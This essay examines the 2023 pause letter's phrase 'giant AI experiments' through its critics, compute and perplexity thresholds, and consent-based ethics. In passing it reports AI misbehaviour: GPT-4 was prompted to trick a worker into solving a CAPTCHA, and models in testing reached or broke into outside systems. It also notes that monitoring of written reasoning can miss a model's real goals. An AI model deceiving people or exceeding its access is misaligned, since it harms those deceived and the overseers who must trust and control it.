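# The phrase "giant AI experiments" in the 2023 pause letter

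## What the 2023 letter said about experiments

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asks AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. GPT-4 is a language model that accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released it a week before the letter's date. Companies make such models through a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months that sets a model's internal parameters from data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was trained mainly to predict the next fragment of text in a document.

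The letter does not state that AI companies are running uncontrolled experiments on society, though its title can be read as making that charge. The word "experiment" is much less important to the letter's argument than the title suggests.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), institute staff wrote the text in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, denied that Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had any role in the drafting. Musk's foundation is a major donor to the institute.

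The number of signatures varies by date and source. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and Reuters gave more than 1,800 two days later. The Future of Life Institute's PDF of the letter, created on 5 May 2023, gives 27,565. In September, the institute reported more than 30,000 in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A February 2026 copy of the letter's web page, kept by Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, shows 33,705, but a later version on the institute's own site shows 31,810. Removals may explain the drop, since the institute admitted early on that people had maliciously added false names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* gives Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as two examples.

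### The text from start to finish

The letter opens with a warning that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be gravely dangerous to society and humanity. It quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, an earlier statement hosted by the institute, which say that advanced AI calls for care and resources in proportion to its importance. According to the letter, nobody is taking that care, and laboratories are instead caught in an "out-of-control race" to build and release ever stronger "digital minds" that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control. "Out-of-control" here describes the competition between companies, not an experiment that lacks a control group.

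The letter then asks four questions, each beginning "Should we". They ask whether people should let machines fill the news and the internet with propaganda and falsehoods, automate every job, even the fulfilling ones, build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The letter does not work through the answers, but it says that "unelected tech leaders" must not be the ones to decide. It says developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be stronger when the possible effects are greater. It also says "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems.

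The letter calls on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange the pause quickly.

The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a severe standard, and the footnote to it cites a weaker one as precedent, an OECD principle requiring only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

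The letter then asks for a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not a pause on AI development in general. A black-box model is one whose inner workings its developers cannot interpret, and emergent capabilities are abilities that appear as models grow, without anyone having designed them. The letter calls for research to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. It also says governments should build up regulators, track large pools of computing power, require ways of marking synthetic media, and establish liability for harm that AI causes. It ends by noting that society has paused other dangerous technologies, and proposes a "long AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have.

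No laboratory paused. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it safe for worried people to speak up.

### Where the word appears

The word "experiments" occurs twice in the letter, once in the title and once in the third note, which cites a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*. *Sparks* uses the word for tests that researchers ran on GPT-4, while the letter's title uses it for an earlier stage, the making of a model. The drafters don't explain this choice in the body, where they write of training, systems, a race and black-box models.

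Someone who knew only the title could therefore come away with beliefs that the body does not support. An experiment usually has a subject, and readers might assume it is the public, but the body names no subject. It asks laboratories to pause training, which happens inside data centres, and does not ask them to withdraw products. The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that the pause would not affect "systems that have already been placed in the market". During the six months, ChatGPT would have stayed open to everyone and the public would still have been exposed to GPT-4, so any experiment on society would have continued. This is a little inconsistent with the letter's four questions, since propaganda and lost jobs come from using models, not from training them.

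An experimenter also wants to find something out, but the letter describes the laboratories as competitors and doesn't attribute that curiosity to them. "Giant" suggests a limit on size, whereas the sentence calling for the pause is about power. The institute used both ideas, writing in the FAQ of "models larger than GPT-4" and proposing the computation used in a training run as a proxy for the resulting model's power.

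The institute explained the title a year later. In *The Pause Letter*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote that the letter used the phrase "giant AI experiments" "because that's what they are." He explained that the people building the next generation of models do not know what capabilities or risks it will have, only that these will be greater than today's. He had already used similar wording in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), which described engineers at the largest companies as racing to push "these giant experiments in machine intelligence" further.

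In Aguirre's account, a training run is an experiment because its outcome is unknown. The letter itself describes models as unpredictable, so this explanation does not seem to have been invented later to justify the title. But elsewhere in the anniversary piece, Aguirre defines "giant AI experiments" as "systems more powerful than GPT-4", which makes the experiment the finished model rather than the process of training it. The outcome of training is also partly predictable. OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final error at predicting text by extrapolating from much smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, though it added that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. Aguirre's claim still holds because it is about capabilities and risks, but "do not know" could describe anything from a blind guess to a forecast with gaps.

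### The objection that the wording inflates the technology

Within days, critics attacked the letter's language, including some whose work it cites. The first note cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, in support of the opening claim about human-competitive intelligence. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, objected on Twitter, as the Mail & Guardian reported: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper." Gebru said the paper warns against this kind of inflated claim.

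Tegmark told Reuters in reply that citing someone means only that they endorse the sentence that cites them, not the whole letter. That defence fails for this citation, because Gebru rejects that sentence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another cited researcher, made a milder version of the same complaint, saying that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make serious risks worse. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, stood by the letter.

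Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded on 31 March in the Distributed AI Research Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language leads people to imagine a sentient being behind machine-made text and therefore to trust the output too readily. People also assign agency to the machine, they argued, which shifts responsibility away from the companies that built it. They added that this language draws attention to imagined harms and away from existing ones, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, synthetic media that reproduces systems of oppression, and the concentration of power in few hands.

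In the wording that PC Gamer quotes, they also put the title's phrase "AI experiments" in quotation marks and called the race towards ever larger ones "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This criticism is more specific than the general complaint about hype. The word "experiment" lends a commercial project some of the standing of science, and calling the race out of control makes it sound as if nobody chose to enter it.

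Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument the same week in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They accused the letter's drafters of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a company's product by repeating the company's claims about it. Their example was the letter's statement that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", which cites OpenAI's own report. They argued that tests designed for humans reveal little about how useful a model is in the world.

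They then paired each speculative harm in the letter's questions with a present one. On propaganda, they wrote that the hard part had always been distributing false text rather than making it. They saw a nearer danger in people relying on mistaken output, as when the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. On the loss of civilisation, they pointed to security holes in chatbots that people were already connecting to email and other software. They also thought that alarm about extraordinary powers would help the companies, which could cite it as a reason to keep their models closed.

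OpenAI's report gives this critique some support. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but its rating in competitive programming fell below the fifth percentile, and the abstract describes it as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". "Becoming human-competitive" was a defensible forecast in March 2023, but as a description of what the model could already do, it relied on the better results.

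The Future of Life Institute responded to the charge of hype in its FAQ. It said that many leading scientists think systems matching the best humans at almost any task are achievable, that several companies have made building them a stated goal, and that no known law of nature forbids them. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," the staff wrote, but if they were right, the consequences for society would be profound. For readers who remained unconvinced, they cited two existing examples. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to generate medicines could generate new biochemical weapons instead, and OpenAI had documented how testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out.

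The institute's staff answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. They listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage, and pointed to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act. This fairly describes the institute's position, but the letter itself never mentions discrimination. The critics also overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addresses none of the harms already occurring. It recommends auditing and liability, which would apply to a faulty chatbot as much as to a superhuman one.

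The critics have turned out to be wrong about capability. By late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. "Human-competitive" now understates their ability on many tasks, and a reader who dismissed the letter in 2023 because it took OpenAI's claims seriously would have been badly prepared for the next three years. But Gebru and colleagues' argument about responsibility never depended on the models being weak. A company decides to start a training run, pays for it and hopes to profit from it, even if the resulting model turns out to be as powerful as the letter feared.

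## What makes a training run a giant experiment

The 2023 letter called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but gave no number for that power. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute proposed measuring power by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, but it named no threshold. On the plainest reading, a run is giant if it uses more operations than GPT-4's did.

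OpenAI left GPT-4's training compute out of its technical report, along with the model's size and hardware, citing competition and safety. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision.

In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. His criticism was fair, because a laboratory cannot tell from "more powerful than GPT-4" whether a run it is planning would exceed the threshold. But OpenAI was withholding the amount of compute it had used to train GPT-4, which would have helped others define that threshold.

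Lawmakers have since set thresholds of their own. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the EU AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU threshold, and could not rule out 22 more that probably fell below it. Fourteen of the 33 have higher compute estimates than GPT-4. The count is well over a year old, so the true number is now higher. The count is also rough, because Epoch infers compute from test scores when developers disclose too little, and in its own checks that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move many of the listed models across the threshold.

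### Why a fixed threshold ages

Companies keep spending more on training, so more models exceed any fixed compute threshold each year. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

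Meanwhile, developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. After t months, a capability that first took C₀ operations takes C₀ × 2^(−t/8). July 2026 is 40 months, or five halvings, after the letter, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 would fall by a factor of 32, from 2 × 10²⁵ operations to about 6 × 10²³. A laboratory could then train a model as capable as GPT-4 with a sixteenth of the compute that triggers the EU rule.

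The answer is sensitive to the assumed eight-month halving time. If the required compute halves every twelve months, the same capability takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations after 40 months, and if it halves every four months, about 2 × 10²². All three results are below the EU line. If nobody revises a threshold, it eventually misses small runs that match the model it was written for and catches many models that are no longer near the frontier.

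The institute may have foreseen that a fixed definition would go out of date. Its FAQ says the pause concerns only "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts", which makes "giant" relative to what everyone else is training at the time. A relative definition avoids that problem, but a laboratory can't tell whether its own run counts without knowing what its competitors are doing.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

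In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring a training run by what it produces instead of what goes into it. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued for using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is calculated on text the model has not seen, using the probability p that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. The average of −log p is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely options.

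Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a stated milestone. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

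OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) pointed to the flat part of the curve, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same despite being almost three years apart. A change in how the models split text into fragments may distort that comparison. If the 2023 letter had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" by perplexity, GPT-5.2 would barely have met the definition.

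Perplexity describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model practises tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

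*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), sets out Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that departs from human intentions.

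Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that can never produce the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. The three also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods under a cap and save them for rapid growth once the cap was lifted or broken. They still support the proposal because a flawed standard can be amended and any delay provides more time.

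A perplexity limit would also become outdated. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

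Kaplan's figures are a strong case against using perplexity alone, though Pachocki did not propose that. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but loss has the advantage that a laboratory can forecast it before training a model, when it can't yet measure the first two.

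### What a laboratory can predict

In the laboratory sense, an experiment is a test whose result the experimenter does not know. OpenAI knew part of GPT-4's result early because it had accurately predicted the final loss from the losses of much smaller models. It fitted those losses to the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute, a and b are constants that describe how loss falls as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute shortly after the run started, too late to inform the decision to begin but without using any partial results.

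The company also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training finished. Most of the predictions were accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

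This method works only on problems that every one of the smaller models solves at least once, given enough attempts, because fitting a curve requires data points. It can therefore extrapolate a skill that small models already have in a weak form, but cannot predict one they lack. Trends can also reverse. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 did far better.

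The letter calls such surprises "emergent capabilities", and researchers disagree about how real they are. Sceptics argue that the scoring creates many of the apparent jumps. If a ten-step task earns a mark only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a jump in the score. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast gives the sceptics some support, since it tracked the average logarithm of the success rate, a measure on which the improvement looks smooth. But a program with one broken step still doesn't run, so the jump matters to people who worry about what a model can do in the world.

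By 2026 the argument had shifted to what a given loss means in practice. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. In a remark that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. His claim is a little too strong, given the HumanEval result, but reinforcement learning has made forecasting harder. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The curve OpenAI fitted to GPT-4's loss would not have shown that change.

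Even a finished model can behave in ways its developers did not expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. "Experiment" is therefore a fair word for a training run when it refers to the model's capabilities and behaviour, but not its loss. In 2023 OpenAI planned to register predictions of various capabilities before large runs and hoped that others would do the same, which would make training more like a scientific experiment.

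### Asilomar and the other precedents

The letter's fifth note gives four examples of dangerous technologies that society has paused: human cloning, human germline modification (changing genes that children inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ adds the halt in recombinant DNA work (joining genetic material from different organisms) and the Asilomar conference of 1975.

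Recombinant DNA was first made in the early 1970s, and scientists halted only certain experiments with it, so the FAQ is imprecise when it says they halted such experiments over hazards in the 1960s and 1970s. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily on work such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and ended the halt after seven months. They agreed that most work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for the research it funded.

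Like the 2023 letter, the 1974 appeal from Berg's group asked for a short, voluntary stop over harms that nobody had yet seen, so that experts could write rules. But the appeal listed the experiments it covered, so a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was included. Berg and several co-signatories worked with the technique themselves. Three DeepMind research scientists signed the 2023 letter, but the heads of the leading AI laboratories did not. The biologists already had means of containment, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, while the letter asked AI laboratories to develop equivalent safeguards during the pause. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, while AI companies pay for their own runs and compete for customers.

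Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work on bird flu, but the halt lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted that pause more than three years later, in December 2017, and replaced it with case-by-case review. Of the cases in the note, these are the closest to what the letter proposed, and they suggest that a pause of "at least six months" could easily have lasted much longer. They also show how much a government can do by withholding money, though that would not have stopped OpenAI.

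The other examples are weaker. Many countries forbid the birth of cloned or gene-edited children, but these bans have no planned end. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Eugenics is the weakest example. Governments that had sterilised people against their will gave up the practice because it was wrong, not as a pause until safety protocols improved. The note's examples do show that societies can give up something they are able to do, which is relevant to claims that AI development is unstoppable.

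### Whether a run can do harm before release

An altered virus can escape from a laboratory before anyone has found a use for it, but in March 2023 it was hard to see how a training run could pose a similar danger. During pretraining, a computer adjusts a model's parameters to predict stored text, and the model takes no action in the outside world. During reinforcement learning, however, the model may run code and use software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

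In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this happened during internal cybersecurity testing, so containment failed during an evaluation, not a training run. In a similar case soon afterward, a model that Meta was still developing broke into a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its setup, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

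Training may still have played a part. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, contributed to some recent incidents. A model can learn a bad behaviour in training that appears only in a later test.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by restricting training as well as testing. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, were also on hold until they met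 stricter security standards. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Staff who receive an alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Part of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) noted research showing that this does not always reflect a model's real goals.

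The two-week pause was much smaller than the one the letter requested, but it weakens the objection that stopping training would do nothing about harms that come from use. By 2026 OpenAI was stopping training runs because of what a model might do before it had any customers.

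## Whether AI companies are experimenting on the public

Most of the harms that worry people about AI come after the public starts using a model. The 2023 letter does not call releasing a model an experiment on society, but by then philosophers and sociologists had been describing new technologies in roughly those terms for forty years. They use "social experiment" to mean introducing a technology into society before anyone knows its effects.

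### Technology as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger made an early version of the case in *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983. They described engineering as a form of social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the main test of whether an experiment is acceptable. People give informed consent when they know what a risk is, are free to refuse it, and agree to bear it. In 1994 Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments" for similar reasons, focusing on how hard it is to predict the risks of a new technology.

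The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when there is too little operational experience with it to judge its benefits and risks straightforwardly. Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, qualifies, but a new bridge of a known design does not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but nuclear waste has to be stored safely for up to 10,000 years. Chatbots are similar. After four years of heavy use, teachers know a good deal about what happens when students ask one for an essay, but nobody has experience of living with a model whose abilities are new.

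Van de Poel wanted a way around the "control dilemma", which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still change it but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people often depend on the technology too much to change it. Van de Poel doubts that better forecasting will solve this, so he recommends introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting it along the way.

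Van de Poel sets sixteen conditions for experimenting with technology responsibly. They rest on four principles from medical ethics: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He compared these principles with three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted the codes' duties to technology. To avoid harm, developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should then scale up deliberately, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. Beneficence requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit. Respect for autonomy requires that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment and that its subjects know about it and be able to influence it and withdraw. Justice requires a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, protection for vulnerable people,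 and compensation for irreversible harm. He does not intend the conditions as a checklist, and he accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

*LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen 2025) sets aside this broad sense of "experiment" and looks at actual research on AI under real conditions. In one example, researchers compared how well phishing emails written by people and by language models deceived 112 Harvard students. Such a study has a question, a researcher and identifiable subjects, so the ordinary rules of research ethics apply, even if researchers sometimes ignore them. *Informed consent is central to research ethics* (Trott) discusses an unauthorised study on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. The forum's users were experimental subjects in the full sense. Someone who lives in a society where chatbots are common is a subject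 only in van de Poel's sense, and it takes further argument to show that anyone has wronged that person.

### The argument from consent

Several writers have offered parts of that argument, which together run as follows. Nobody can know the effects of frontier AI in advance. People who never agreed to its release bear the risk. Exposing people to such a risk is wrong unless they consent or a legitimate public body approves on their behalf. Companies should therefore stop until they have that consent or approval.

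Mollen gives good reasons to think the effects are unpredictable. Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's performance, cover abilities that researchers already know about, and a model that scores well in the laboratory may not perform well in a school or a hospital. No test of a model alone can measure its effect on employment. Experts can forecast such wider effects, but their forecasts are speculative. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, illustrated the problem on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). A developer can check that a flight-booking program never schedules a departure after the date the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody can list the equivalent checks for a system that invents new physics.

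Two days after the letter's date, Yuval Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made the comparison with medicine in the New York Times. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, they pointed out that drug companies cannot sell a new medicine without rigorous safety checks, and argued that companies should not push systems as powerful as GPT-4 into billions of lives faster than cultures can absorb them. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* also quotes Harari calling for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for new technology.

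Their essay opens with a more frightening comparison, to an airliner that half of its engineers think has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The figure comes from a 2022 survey in which half the researchers put the chance of future AI systems causing human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 10 per cent or more. It is therefore better evidence for caution about later models than for withholding GPT-4. The drug comparison is stronger, though it does not rule out trying AI on people, since drug companies test unproven medicines on humans. But they start with a few volunteers, follow a written protocol and need a regulator's permission to sell the drug.

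Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec for *Why They're Worried* (2023) that an engineer with a new way to build a bridge won't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". He was objecting to the lack of testing more than the lack of consent. But a bridge engineer can calculate loads and test materials before anyone drives across, and if Mollen is right, AI developers have no equally good substitute for testing through public use.

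Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, makes the charge most directly in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed men with syphilis for four decades, led bioethicists to write rules for research on human subjects. Taylor argues that generative AI is also an experiment on human subjects, "one that is being conducted upon us", but has no comparable rules. She objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, even though they are the subjects of the experiment. The harms she lists are real but modest beside Tuskegee: students cheating in exams, lawyers filing briefs with invented citations, and a weaker shared sense of what is true.

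In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes the danger as the death of everyone. He imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, though the driver asks the people he would put at risk and Altman does not. OpenAI released the model the day after the paper's date. Häggström admits that the cases also differ because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from a new model, and both the possible benefit and the possible loss are vastly larger.

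Häggström would not object to a risk of one in 10³⁰, because crossing a street is more dangerous. So the premise that exposure without consent is wrong holds only if the risk is serious or the developer cannot show that it is small. He puts the burden of proof on the developers. A reader who thinks the danger from a given model is negligible can accept everything he says about consent and still see nothing wrong with the model's release.

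### What the word "experiment" adds

Some philosophers of technology see no use in calling technology a social experiment. Mollen reports in a footnote that Martin Peterson considers the description essentially irrelevant. This view is understandable, because a company that exposes people to a grave risk they did not accept wrongs them whether or not anyone calls the exposure an experiment, and if the risk is trivial, the label cannot make the exposure wrong. The objection does not affect the consent argument, since none of its premises uses the word "experiment", but it does defeat a slogan about experiments on humanity that gives no account of the risk.

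Mollen also cites critics, including Sven Ove Hansson, who think writers have stretched the concept so far that it has no analytical value. Taylor's essay shows the problem, since she applies the word to biometric payment systems in refugee camps, to rent-free homes whose tenants serve as subjects of marketing research, and to generative AI as a whole. The camps and the homes each have an organiser who wants information from a known group. Van de Poel concedes that a social experiment often has no distinct experimenter, and without one it is hard to tell an experiment from social change in general. This objection is weaker for AI companies, because they watch how people use their models and change the models in response.

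AI companies have also described their own products as experiments. When Google released its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, the day before the letter's date, it called Bard "an early experiment". The following month, Irina Raicu gave other examples in *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*. The chat platform Discord warned that its AI assistant, Clyde, was "experimental" and might produce harmful or inaccurate content, and users soon tricked it into explaining how to make napalm. Raicu also quotes a Bloomberg report in which some Google employees said that their leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. She suspected that companies hoped the word alone would protect them from liability.

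Companies that use these labels are not conceding the critics' argument. When a hospital calls a treatment experimental, its doctors take on extra duties to the patient. Google used the word to lower users' expectations, which is closer to a disclaimer. An on-screen warning helps inform users, as van de Poel requires, but it does nothing for a person about whom the chatbot gives someone else false information.

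### Who could give consent

A company could not ask all eight billion people for their consent to being exposed to AI. Van de Poel doubts that it should, because requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto a technology, however much it benefited the rest. Consent is easier to require in medicine, where a patient usually bears the risk of a treatment alone and can refuse it without depriving others of it. A chemical plant, by contrast, exposes the whole town to the risk of an explosion, so residents cannot refuse that risk individually.

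Martin and Schinzinger saw this difficulty and proposed a substitute, in which someone would publish the information that a rational person needs and a group with the same interests and exposure would consent on the public's behalf. Van de Poel finds this unclear. If the group must be unanimous, one member can still block the experiment, and if a majority is enough, the people it outvotes have not consented. Häggström notes that Hansson would not call it "informed consent" if individuals cannot opt out.

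The information needed for informed consent may not even exist. In an ordinary drug trial, doctors usually know what kinds of harm are possible, if not how likely they are, but with a new technology the kinds of harm may be unknown too. Yampolskiy asked on Triggernometry (2026), another podcast, "Do 8 billion people agree to this experiment?" He also holds that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do, which seems to imply that nobody could give informed consent to one, even if a company asked. That goes too far as a general rule, because people can knowingly accept uncertainty, as volunteers do in the first trials of a drug, but it is more persuasive when the unknown outcomes include everyone's death. If consent were impossible in principle, a six-month pause would not help, and Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He compares building it to gain-of-function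 research on viruses and says, "Don't do that type of experiment."

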